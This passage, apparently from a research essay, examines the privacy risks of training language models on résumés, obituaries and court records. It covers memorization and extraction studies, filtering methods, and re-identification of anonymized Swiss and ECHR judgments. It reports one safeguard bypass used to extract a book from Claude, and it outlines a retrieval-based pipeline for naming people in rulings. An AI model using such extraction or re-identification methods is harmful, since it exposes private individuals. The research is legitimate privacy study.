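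Older résumés can contain even more sensitive details. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, an audit of scanned tobacco-industry documents, reports that 43.6% of the résumés in a sample had a date of birth and 7.7% had a Social Security number. Employers at the time routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect privacy mainly by blurring faces. They ran a face detector over the images, and the download script blurs whatever it marked unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues tested this by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, only Amazon's detector found a face, and the researchers checked these and found that 854 showed real people. At that rate, the blurring missed faces in 100 million to 119 million images in the full collection. Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, so small that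 a stranger would struggle to recognize them. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a young child.

Even perfect blurring would not remove personal information from the captions. One image in the sample shows a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gives the child's full name and condition. CommonPool's makers didn't try to remove even obvious identifiers from the text. They distribute the collection as a list of links and captions, not as image files, so a caption stays on the list after its image goes offline. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked.

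### What an obituary gives away

The child's caption probably came from a news story or a blog. Obituaries routinely publish details just as intimate, and families write most of them voluntarily. The obituary of Nora Veldt's father might read like this:

> Gerald Amsel, 71, died at home on March 3 after nine years with Huntington's disease. He leaves his wife, Ruth (née Kowal); his daughter, Nora Veldt, and grandson, Theo, of Mill Creek; and his son, Peter, who came home in time to say goodbye. The family will receive friends at 14 Alder Street on Friday from four o'clock. The funeral home's number is 555-0142.

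Everyone in this notice except Gerald is alive. The notice names Nora's son, whom a federal court filing would have to identify by initials only. It gives Ruth's maiden name, which some banks still use as a security question, and her address, just as she begins living alone. The line about Peter hints at a long estrangement.

The notice implies the most sensitive fact about Nora without stating it. Each child of a parent with Huntington's has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it, so anyone who knows this can infer something about her health and Peter's from the notice's first sentence. Nora may never have taken the test, and many people at risk prefer not to know.

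Ruth named the disease because friends would ask, and gave the address because she wanted them to come. In Nissenbaum's terms, the notice is meant to inform a community of a death so that its members can mourn and help. If a life insurer asks a chatbot about Nora and it discloses her father's diagnosis, the disclosure serves neither purpose.

Obituaries are an awkward case for Brown and colleagues' proposal to train only on text meant for the public, because the proposal works best when a text has one author who is also its subject. Ruth meant hers for the public, or at least for a local newspaper's readers. Genealogists and historians have relied on death notices for generations, and most people haven't found it improper. If her intention settles the matter, the obituary can go into the corpus, including Nora's health risk and Theo's name. But neither Nora nor Theo wrote it, and Theo was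 in no position to object.

### Why pattern filters miss the story

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) says that teams removing personal information from a pretraining corpus mostly use regular expressions, because running a model over trillions of tokens costs too much. A regular expression is a pattern that describes the shape of a string, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits. The developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) used them to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers.

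A filter for phone numbers would remove from Gerald's obituary only the funeral home's number, which is the one harmless detail in the notice. It would miss the disease, the address, the maiden name and the reconciliation, because they appear in ordinary sentences and have no distinctive format to search for.

More elaborate detectors also recognize names and addresses, but they still miss many kinds of sensitive information. When the RVL-CDIP auditors compared four commercial and open tools with their own reading of the documents, none of the four could detect seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information on their list. The tools that looked for addresses couldn't distinguish home addresses from office addresses. Even for Social Security numbers, which have a fixed format, Presidio found 97% of the documents containing one, while Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. The auditors eventually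 had people annotate the documents by hand.

Health information was hard to replace even after the researchers had found it. They replaced most sensitive details with realistic fakes, such as one birth date for another, but health notes had no standard form to imitate. One document might say "good health" and another might list a person's height, weight and eye color, so they erased those passages.

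Newer filters use language models, which can easily tell that a sentence describes an illness. OpenAI trained a small model to detect personal information, partly on examples labeled by a larger model (OpenAI, 2026). The builders of Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, also filter with a language model, which shows that this is now feasible at that scale. According to *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026), the Dolma 3 filter targets identifying details and may remove sensitive facts linked to them, but corpus developers have seldom tried to detect sensitive facts specifically.

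A filter that recognizes a mention of an illness must still determine whether to remove it. The folk singer Woody Guthrie also died of Huntington's disease, and a model without that fact would be worse. A sentence reporting Guthrie's death and one reporting Gerald's can be identical apart from the name. To keep the first and remove the second, a filter needs information about who the person was, whether the public has a reason to care, and who else the fact affects. The effect on others is particularly hard to account for, since a filter that protects only living people would leave in a dead man's diagnosis even when it affects his living relatives.

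### Mass copying: the Afterlife case

Some people also copy obituaries to make money. The Federal Court case *Thomson v. Afterlife Network Inc* (2019) concerned a Canadian website that claimed to hold 1,141,790 obituaries, taken with their photographs from funeral homes and newspapers. Afterlife sold advertisements, flowers and "virtual candles" on the same pages, and claimed in its terms of service to own the copyright.

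Dawn Thomson wrote an obituary for her father in January 2017 and let a funeral home and a community channel publish it. A year later she found it on the website Afterlife. She sued on behalf of everyone in Canada whose obituary or photograph the site had copied. Some families found wrong details added, or flowers for sale beneath notices that asked people not to send any. Afterlife took down some obituaries on request but refused to remove others. About a month after the suit began, it closed the site and sent visitors to a new one, Everhere, under the same director. Afterlife didn't defend the case.

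Justice Kane held that the obituaries were original works, because the families had used skill and judgment in choosing what to say, and that Afterlife had infringed their copyright. She awarded C$10 million in statutory damages, about C$5 per work, and another C$10 million for the distress. The statutory minimum of C$500 per work would have totalled about C$1 billion for the roughly two million texts and photographs, a sum she considered grossly disproportionate.

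Thomson's other claim was closer to the real complaint, but it failed. Canadian law gives authors "moral rights", which someone infringes by using a work in association with a product in a way that harms the author's honor or reputation. Thomson said she was mortified that people might think she was profiting from her father's death, and others in the class said much the same. Justice Kane accepted that they were sincere, but precedent also required objective evidence, such as expert testimony or a survey of public opinion, and they had offered none.

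The families' statements are good evidence that copying a public text can violate the norms under which people shared it. They are weaker evidence about AI training, because the selling upset these families most, and text in a pretraining corpus isn't displayed beside candles for sale. As with court opinions, copyright gives no rights to the people described, so Ruth could sue over Gerald's obituary but Nora couldn't, although Nora has more to lose from it. Copyright also covers only the wording, not the facts.

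Afterlife's owner seems to have noticed this last point, since the obituaries on its successor site, Everhere, appeared to follow a template instead of copying the families' text. Thomson's lawyer, Erin Best, told Global News that the decision would deter others (*‘Obituary piracy’ website ordered to pay $20 million in class action ruling*). It may have deterred word-for-word copying, but Everhere already appeared to avoid that, and the judge declined to extend the injunction to obituaries that families had not yet written.

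### AI-written obituaries

Language models then made rewriting almost effortless. In *The unsettling scourge of obituary spam* (2024), Mia Sato of The Verge described websites that track searches for news of a death and quickly publish pages to catch the traffic, many apparently written by AI. Beth Mazur, an advocate for people with chronic illness, died in December 2023. Pages soon appeared claiming that Brian Vastag, a journalist who had worked with her, had died on the same day, though he was alive. Friends read them near the top of Google's results and began calling one another with the news.

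The Afterlife ruling would be little help to Vastag or to Mazur's family, because a page that invents a death doesn't copy anyone's writing. In March 2024 Google announced that it would act against pages mass-produced to attract search traffic, whether written by people or software. That helps with search results, but a page that ranks poorly can still end up in a crawl. A chatbot that searches the web could also present a false death notice as true and link to it as support.

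Rewritten obituaries may also weaken deduplication, a common protection against memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text when it appears more often in the corpus. Developers therefore remove duplicates, which in C4 meant any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. That would catch Afterlife's copies of a notice but miss ten versions that each gave Gerald's illness, Nora's name and the town of Mill Creek in different wording. The paper measured word-for-word repetition, so its result doesn't show that paraphrases have the same effect, but a model trained on the same fact ten times has more opportunity to learn it.

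No published study appears to have measured how much language models memorize obituaries. The closest research tends to measure personal information that detectors can find. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, for instance, tested how readily a family of open models repeats email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. An obituary that ran once in a small newspaper may well leave nothing recoverable in a model's weights. There is currently no good basis for guessing whether the same is true of one that a dozen sites have rewritten.

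### The dead and their relatives in law

The GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, doesn't apply to the personal data of the dead, but its preamble lets member states make their own rules for that data. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for a dead person's data to be corrected or erased, unless the person had forbidden it, and France lets people leave instructions for their data. A developer that trains on European obituaries therefore has different obligations depending on where each person lived and when they died.

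Gerald's relatives have the full protection of the GDPR wherever in the EU they live. Their names, town and relationship to him are their personal data, and in some cases his diagnosis is too. In 2007 the EU's privacy regulators gave the example of a dead woman whose hemophilia also revealed something about her living son, because the disease is hereditary. Under the GDPR's preamble, the risk of a disease is health data, so Gerald's Huntington's, as a fact about Nora, falls into the special categories of data that Article 9 in principle forbids anyone to process.

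Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover facts published by somebody else, and obituaries are nearly always published by somebody else. Even if Ruth waived the protection for her own maiden name, she couldn't waive it for information about her daughter's health.

American relatives have much less legal protection. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court recognized a family's own privacy interest and let the government withhold photographs of the body of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer. But like the decision about Charles Medico's rap sheet, the ruling interprets the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't bind newspapers or AI developers. California's privacy law exempts government records and also "widely distributed media", which probably include a newspaper's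 obituary page.

Hong and colleagues argue that such exemptions shouldn't protect indiscriminate scraping. A business must have a reasonable basis for believing that the information was lawfully made public, and it can't have one if its crawler never checks where a page came from. This argument is persuasive for a résumé on an unknown image server but less so for Gerald's obituary, because a developer who checked would find that his widow had paid the newspaper to print it.

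## Do models memorize court records? Experiments with human rights judgments

A model pretrained on a court opinion may retain nothing specific from it or may reproduce whole sentences when given the right prompt. Several researchers have studied this with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears individuals' complaints against states and describes the applicants' lives in detail. Small models fine-tuned on these judgments reproduced many of the names in them. In ordinary pretraining, models usually memorize far less of a text that appears only once, but the risk rises steeply with the number of copies.

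### Measuring memorization

In the standard test, researchers take 100 consecutive tokens from a known training document, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. A match counts as verbatim extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this test as the most common method in both research papers and AI companies' reports. Near-verbatim extraction allows small differences, such as up to five changed, added or missing tokens, so output with one wrong word can still count.

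Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data. It usually relies on models' tendency to assign higher probabilities to text they have seen. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A landlord couldn't use membership inference to learn anything about Nora Veldt that isn't in the published opinion, but it could help Nora show that a developer had trained on the opinion.

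A team led by Nicholas Carlini first extracted training data from a large language model, GPT-2, in 2021. The team recovered hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

A model can sometimes complete a passage correctly by guessing, without having memorized it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, on Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and on similar passages from after it, which the model can't have memorized. When the missing ending was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the old passages exactly, but also about 1.84% of the new ones. Guessing could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token endings, the rates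 were 0.74% for the old passages and at most 0.04% for the new ones.

This is a problem for anyone studying court records because the most private facts in them are short. A model that supplies the single word "depression" after "she spent three weeks in the hospital with" may be guessing, without having learned anything about Nora. Some tests on contact details raise similar doubts. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) completed 13.6% of 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses when given the text before them. It completed about 20% of the email addresses but only 3–5% of the phone numbers. Guessing may explain part of that difference, since an email address often contains its owner's name.

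A model can also memorize text that nobody could realistically extract from it. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

### Fine-tuning on human rights judgments

The most detailed study of leakage from court text is *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, by Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, on the "facts" sections of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized dataset. Theirs had 118,161 records, each containing one numbered fact of about 88 tokens on average. Name-tagging software found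 16,133 different personal names in the dataset, at least 90% of which occurred fewer than three times.

The researchers defined three kinds of leakage, which differ in how much the attacker already knows. An invented record can illustrate them:

> Marek Dolny spent May 2001 in a prison hospital with tuberculosis.

In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the dataset, generates a lot of text from the model, and collects the names in it. Finding a name such as "Marek Dolny" suggests that he appears in the judgments but doesn't show why. In reconstruction, the attacker has a sentence with the name blacked out and tries to recover the name. In inference, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right name and only has to pick it. For court records, reconstruction and inference are more worrying than extraction because they attach a name to an illness or an accusation.

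Lukas and colleagues excluded names that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, so the leaks they counted should come from the judgments. They repeated the experiment with two defenses. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the model, and scrubbing uses software to replace personal details with a blank before training. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

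| Measure | No defense | Differential privacy | Scrubbing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction: share of the dataset's names found | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Extraction: share of generated names that were in the dataset | 30% | 3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct name restored | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference: correct name picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
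| Perplexity (lower means better prediction) | 9 | 14 | 16 |

Random guessing would pick the right name from 100 candidates about 1% of the time, so 70% is a severe leak. With 500 candidates, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time. With 100 candidates, the same attack succeeded 50% of the time on emails from the energy company Enron and 28% of the time on reviews of healthcare providers. The researchers suggest that more structured text leaks more because names recur in similar sentences. Court documents in most countries are at least as formulaic.

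Larger models generally leaked more. Extraction revealed 9% of the names from GPT-2 Small and 23% from GPT-2 Large. But the largest model restored 13% of the blacked-out names in the judgments, compared with 18% for GPT-2 Large.

### What the defenses achieved

Differential privacy reduced leakage much more than its formal guarantee would suggest. The researchers used ε = 8, which in principle lets one record multiply the probability of a training outcome by nearly 3,000. Yet leakage fell by roughly 90% or more on most measures. Names that occurred once sometimes leaked from the undefended models but never from the protected ones.

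Most of the remaining risk comes from repetition, the weakness Brown and colleagues had pointed out. Each numbered fact in the dataset was a separate record, so an applicant named in ten facts appeared in ten records. Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides who contributed a record, which is different from hiding whom it is about.

Scrubbing seems to have done even better, but the test was circular because the researchers used the same tagging software to remove names and to look for leaked ones. A name that the software failed to recognize would stay in the training data and go uncounted if it leaked. The researchers acknowledge this and cite an earlier test on judgments from the same court, in which a tagger that hadn't been trained on hand-labeled examples found 77% of the personal details. If scrubbing misses close to a quarter of the details, its true leakage rate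 is unlikely to be zero.

The software also removed much that a lawyer would want to keep. Its 21 categories included dates, places, organizations, sums of money and the names of laws. Dolny's record would lose his name and the month but keep the prison hospital and the tuberculosis. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step, rose from 9 to 16. The masking itself caused some of that increase, because the undefended model's perplexity also rose, to 14, when the researchers masked personal details.

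These percentages don't carry over to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Fine-tuning concentrates the last stage of training on a small dataset, whereas a judgment in a pretraining corpus is a tiny part of trillions of tokens, so the study probably overstates what a model retains from pretraining. Current chatbots also run on much larger models than GPT-2, which makes the study more likely to understate memorization. The attackers in the study could see the model's full list of probabilities for the next token, which an ordinary chatbot user can't. There is no simple way to adjust for these differences because memorization in pretraining is hard to forecast even from smaller models, as *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes. The results are most relevant to a court or law firm that fine-tunes a small model on its own case files.

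### Planting court texts in a pretraining corpus

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studies pretraining directly by training models from scratch and planting known texts in the corpus. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and learned from 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text. For each combination of model size and corpus size, the researchers trained one model with the planted texts and one without. They randomly chose how many times each text appeared, from zero to 256. Some sentences are easier to learn than others, and random assignment helps separate that effect from the effect of repetition, which is hard to do in an ordinary corpus.

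Wei and colleagues planted short biographies taken from the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases, which introduce the applicant. They also planted biographies of invented people, each with details such as a birthplace, birth date, university and email address.

Repetition had a large effect. When the 100-billion-token corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied missing personal details with nearly 100% accuracy if given the preceding text. Its accuracy was much lower when given only the person's name, a test the researchers could run only on the invented biographies. That is somewhat reassuring about Nora's landlord, who starts with a name rather than half a page of the opinion. But Wei and colleagues stress that their tests give a lower limit on what the models retain.

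Membership inference showed the same pattern. On the invented biographies, a simple attack against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens had an AUC of 0.54 for texts that appeared once in the training data, 0.65 for those that appeared four times, 0.90 for 16 times, and 1.0 for 64 times. The attack could barely distinguish texts that appeared once from texts that never appeared.

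Models memorized a text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus, so memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the corpus. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter ones and needed fewer copies to do it.

The timing experiments used only the smaller models. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training showed no measurable memorization by the end, because later training overwrote them. Texts that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to recover than texts spread throughout.

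Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Dilution lowers the risk for each person, but a larger web crawl also contains records about more people. To place sensitive text early, a developer must first identify it, and could then remove it instead. The timing result is still useful as a warning that saving court opinions for the final stage of training, because they are clean and well edited, would make them easier to extract.

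In another Hubble experiment, models trained on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies still learned the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases answered questions that gave only a name more accurately than the one trained on exact copies. Ten spam-site rewrites of Gerald Amsel's obituary could therefore be worse for Nora than ten exact copies, at least if someone asks about the family by name.

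Wei and colleagues found it difficult to remove a biography from a model after training. They tried three "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it loses specific information. All three weakened the model's recall of the targeted biographies, but also of similar ones it was supposed to keep.

### One dismissal and 200 arrest stories

Two invented records about the same man show how much repetition can matter. A local newspaper reports an arrest, and 200 websites carry the story:

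> Owen Brandl, 34, of Mill Creek, is accused of taking $1,900 from the pharmacy where he works, police said Tuesday.

Four months later the prosecutor drops the case. The only public trace is a line in the court's docket, its running list of events in each case:

> 10/02/2019. State v. Brandl. Charge dismissed on the prosecution's motion.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap between the two. Its tests recovered 3 of 1,806 real Enron email addresses that occurred once in the training data, and 1,191 of 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. If the same rates applied to news stories and docket entries, which is uncertain, the accusation would have about a 27% chance of being recoverable and the dismissal about 0.2%.

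Both numbers would be smaller for a modern corpus. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times Hubble's larger corpus. Because memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, 200 copies among 15 trillion tokens would correspond to about seven copies in Hubble, and the dismissal to a thirtieth of a copy. Seven copies falls between the four-copy and 16-copy groups, where membership inference was already well above chance.

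If all 200 sites printed identical text and the developer kept only one copy, deduplication would make the arrest story as hard to recover as the docket entry. But websites cut paragraphs and change wording, so edited versions can survive. *Merlin* (2026), summarizing earlier research, puts the effect of a near-duplicate at about 0.8 of an exact copy, so 50 surviving versions would count as 1 + 49 × 0.8, or about 40 copies. After adjusting for corpus size, that is equivalent to a little over one copy in Hubble, and an 8-billion-parameter model would barely retain the story. A much larger model might retain it, but these experiments don't show how much larger it would have to be.

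Even a record that appears only once in the training data carries some risk of being copied. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined Comma, a model trained on the Common Pile, which includes millions of court cases. It looked at 1,358 outputs in which Comma, given the opening of a text, had copied a long passage from its training data. The first 50 tokens of the copied passage occurred only once in the corpus in 19% of these outputs, and at least 100 times in another 40%. Most documents in a deduplicated corpus occur once, so the 19% is compatible with a tiny risk for any one of them, but a tiny risk across millions of cases can still expose many people.

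Brandl's problem is that a model can be trained on both records and retain only the damaging one. Training on complete and accurate court data doesn't prevent this, because the corpus still contains far more copies of the accusation.

### Tests on production models

The best recent evidence about commercial models comes from books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 11 copyrighted books and some older ones from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. But in one run, after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, Claude reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Gemini and Grok reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same book without any bypass. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%.

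The researchers chose their settings separately for each model, so these figures don't rank the companies, and newer models have since replaced all four. The experiments do show that a commercial model can hold very long texts in its weights, and that training it to refuse doesn't remove them. (Whether such a model legally contains personal data is a separate question under the GDPR.)

The web is full of copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, so it is a poor proxy for a custody ruling. The court records most like it are famous Supreme Court opinions, which lawyers quote constantly and which rarely contain private details. No one appears to have published a similar test of ordinary court records on a production model. Outsiders would struggle to run one because they don't know which records a company trained on or how many copies of each it kept. On the available evidence, a chatbot that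 reveals Nora's hospital stay is more likely to have found the opinion through a web search than to have memorized it.

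## Identifying people in anonymized Swiss judgments

European courts usually remove people's names from judgments before publishing them. *Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023) tested whether language models could restore the names in Swiss judgments, and the models almost always failed. But current models don't have the main weaknesses of the models tested, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study.

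### Why European courts remove names

Courts in the European Union must make their decisions public so that people can learn how judges interpret the law and hold them to account, but the people in those decisions also have a right to privacy. *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 2023) explains that courts reconcile the two by anonymizing decisions before publication, except for the European Court of Human Rights, which names most applicants. Swiss law similarly requires the Federal Supreme Court to publish its rulings "in principle in anonymized form" to protect the people they mention, according to a ruling reproduced by Omnilex, a legal research service.

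Under German law, and similarly under the GDPR, a judgment is anonymous if identifying someone in it would take an unreasonable amount of time, money and labor. Better software reduces that effort, so a judgment can lose its anonymity even if its text stays the same.

Courts must keep the details that explain a decision, such as whether the doctor in a malpractice case was a specialist. Deciding what to remove is slow, which helps explain why only 2.3% of German decisions appeared on official free websites in the decade before Deuber and colleagues wrote. Mistakes can also lead to lawsuits. heise online's *Anonymization error* describes a German decision that a court had anonymized badly. The person concerned sued Openjur, a free database that had republished it, and lost. The Hamburg Regional Court held that a database isn't liable for the court's mistake, at least if it publishes for journalistic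 purposes.

### What 93% recall leaves exposed

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles about 7,000 cases a year. Its paralegals anonymize the rulings with a program called Anom2, as Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues describe in *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings* (2023). When a paralegal opens a ruling, Anom2 suggests terms to remove and a replacement for each, and the paralegal can mark others. Whether to remove a term depends on context. For example, the paralegal must remove "Zurich" when it is part of an insurance company's name but can keep it when it means the city.

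To improve the suggestions, Niklaus and colleagues trained models on 119,156 past rulings in German, French and Italian, using the paralegals' deletions as the correct answers. A general multilingual model found 83.76% of the terms that paralegals had removed (its recall), and one first trained on Swiss legal texts found 92.57%. Nyffenegger and colleagues report these figures as 83% and 93%. The court's head of IT was still presenting the legally trained model at a conference in 2026, with recall of about 92% (Brunner, *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*).

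If a ruling contains 40 identifying mentions, software with 93% recall misses 2.8 of them on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is 0.93⁴⁰, or about 5%.

| Recall | Average number missed out of 40 | Chance of missing at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83% | 6.8 | Over 99.9% |
| 93% | 2.8 | 95% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33% |

The last column matters most. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) assumes that a single missed name always identifies the person, so it measures the risk as the share of texts with at least one miss. For 99 out of 100 such rulings to have no misses, the software could miss only about one mention in 4,000.

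The model's misses aren't independent. It processes one sentence at a time, so it may detect a surname in one sentence and miss it in the next. Anom2 therefore replaces every term it detects throughout the ruling. This raises recall to about 95%, but the share of correct suggestions falls from 92% to 83%, so paralegals have more wrong suggestions to reject. The terms still missed probably appear only once, such as a misspelled surname or the name of a daughter's school.

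Paralegals are responsible for catching those. The study can't measure how often they fail, because its data counts a name they missed as a word they were right to keep.

German researchers have reached higher recall. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the final report on the AnGer project, gives more than 99% for high-risk passages, such as names and addresses, in ten of eleven legal fields. The Swiss figure also covers less revealing terms, so the two aren't directly comparable. Recall also depended heavily on the type of court. Before the researchers retrained it, a model with 99.34% recall on local courts' judgments found only 95.76% of the high-risk passages in higher regional courts' judgments. They consider the final system at least as good as ordinary manual anonymization, which suggests that published judgments already contain some names that people missed.

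### One person from 7,673 rulings

The facts in a ruling can identify someone even without names, as they would Nora Veldt. Earlier Swiss research had shown this for companies. Researchers at the University of Zurich took less than an hour to identify drug companies and their medicines in 84% of the judgments they studied, though they could look both up in official data, according to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*.

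Nyffenegger and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people in 7,673 Federal Supreme Court rulings from 2019. They masked the anonymized party in each ruling and asked the models for the name. Only the court knew the answers, so Brunner checked the plausible guesses. Only two models, both trained on legal texts, identified anyone, and they found a single person. Most of the other answers were words from the ruling, single letters or blanks.

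The researchers tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on only the 50 rulings for which other models had made the most plausible guesses. GPT-4 most often answered "I don't know", although the prompt told it to guess. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it not to make things up or reveal personal data. If so, the result is evidence that GPT-4 was reluctant to name people, but only weak evidence about whether it could identify them.

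Another weakness of the main test is that nobody knows how many of the people in those rulings were identifiable. The researchers therefore assembled seven rulings in which identification was definitely possible. They matched each ruling to newspaper coverage by hand, using details such as the file number or the length of the sentence, and gathered about 100 articles on each case. Then they mixed in 1,000 unrelated articles.

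Without the articles, no model identified anyone. With them, the attack worked in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 summarized the ruling, keeping the facts that a newspaper would be likely to mention.
2. A search program found the five newspaper passages closest in meaning to the summary.
3. A model read the summary and the passages and named the masked person.

GPT-4 identified five of the seven people and GPT-3.5 identified four, though each gave a full name only once. Both missed the two cases that the researchers had found easiest. With only seven rulings, GPT-4's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and the researchers had chosen cases they knew to be solvable. Still, the models went from identifying no one in these rulings to identifying most of the people once they had the right articles, so missing information may explain much of their failure on the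 7,673 rulings.

### Why Wikipedia biographies were easier

Nyffenegger and colleagues also took 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, paraphrased them, masked the subject's name and gave the models the first 1,000 characters. GPT-4 got the name at least partly right for 71% of the biographies, and GPT-3.5 for 52%. The scoring was lenient, since a model had five guesses and "Max Orwell" counted as correct for George Orwell. But always guessing the most common English names scored 11%.

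An invented Swiss ruling shows why court cases are harder:

> A., a veterinarian, appeals against a sentence of six years for setting fire to B.'s hayloft with a marine flare.

One newspaper article reports that the Federal Supreme Court has upheld a six-year sentence for a fire in the village of Oberlauen. An older article says police arrested a local vet over the fire. A third, from before the fire, profiles Reto Falkner, the only vet in Oberlauen. None of the articles connects Falkner to the ruling, so a model has to find and combine all three to make the connection.

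Identifying the subject of an anonymized Wikipedia biography requires much less of a model than identifying someone in a court ruling. The subject is well known, the text gives many places, dates and achievements, and the original article was probably in the model's training data, so the model can recall the name from a single source. A ruling is mostly legal argument, and the court has already removed many identifying details. The Wikipedia result shows that GPT-4 could recognize people who were well covered in its training data, but it is a poor guide to whether the model could identify a little-known person in a ruling, such as a vet from Oberlauen.

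### What has changed since 2023

Nyffenegger and colleagues judged the risk to be minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases and urged courts to run such tests regularly. Three limits of their experiment no longer apply to an attacker.

The models tested were small. The two that identified someone had 561 million parameters each, and the largest model run on the full set of rulings had 13 billion. On the Wikipedia biographies, larger models generally did better.

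The researchers also cut each ruling off at 10,000 characters, and many of the models could process only 512 tokens, less than two pages. Revealing details near the end of a long ruling therefore never reached them. Current models can process a whole ruling along with many newspaper articles.

Finally, none of the models could search the web. The researchers had to work painstakingly to find the articles for seven rulings, but a current chatbot with a search tool can attempt this by itself. Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026) found that such agents have identified people in anonymized interviews. Agents are also good at combining weak clues. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents identified people from anonymized film ratings. When given the least information, they recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. Film ratings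 are very different from judgments, but the agents mostly need a prompt, whereas the older method needed an expert to design it. The legal definition of anonymity depends on how much effort of this kind identification takes.

Even better models can't identify someone if the necessary information doesn't exist. Evert reports an experiment in which six people tried to identify those involved in ten German local-court judgments, with web access and 35 minutes for each judgment. They identified no private individuals but made many false matches, including one to a press report of a similar accident whose date was exactly one month off. In a separate test on 17 cases that were more prominent, the few successes came mostly from press coverage. The risk of identification is therefore probably greatest for people whose cases made the news, and the Federal Supreme Court hears many such cases. False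 matches are also dangerous, because a chatbot that makes the same mistake could attach a stranger's name to a crime.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss test with current models. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) still relied on the original test for its account of the risk that language models pose to court decisions. The closest newer experiments, in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with the personal details masked. Software filled in the masked details with the help of background documents and then ranked the 127 possible names. The right name was in the top ten for about a third of the judgments, compared with 8% by chance. When the background documents included the original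 judgments, the figure was about 60%.

The same researchers tested a newer reasoning model in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025). The model restored only 6–7% of direct identifiers, such as names, from general background documents, but about 80% when it was given the unredacted originals. This is mildly reassuring for Switzerland, where unredacted rulings stay inside the court. But the model had 4 billion parameters and no web search, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a current chatbot could do.

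### Rewording distinctive phrases

Redaction leaves the words around the blanks unchanged, so anyone who has the original documents, or remembers an unusual phrase from one, can search for the phrase and find the source. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, call this search-based linkage and propose a defense. They tested the defense on 252 redacted European Court of Human Rights judgments, drawn from a collection of 13,759.

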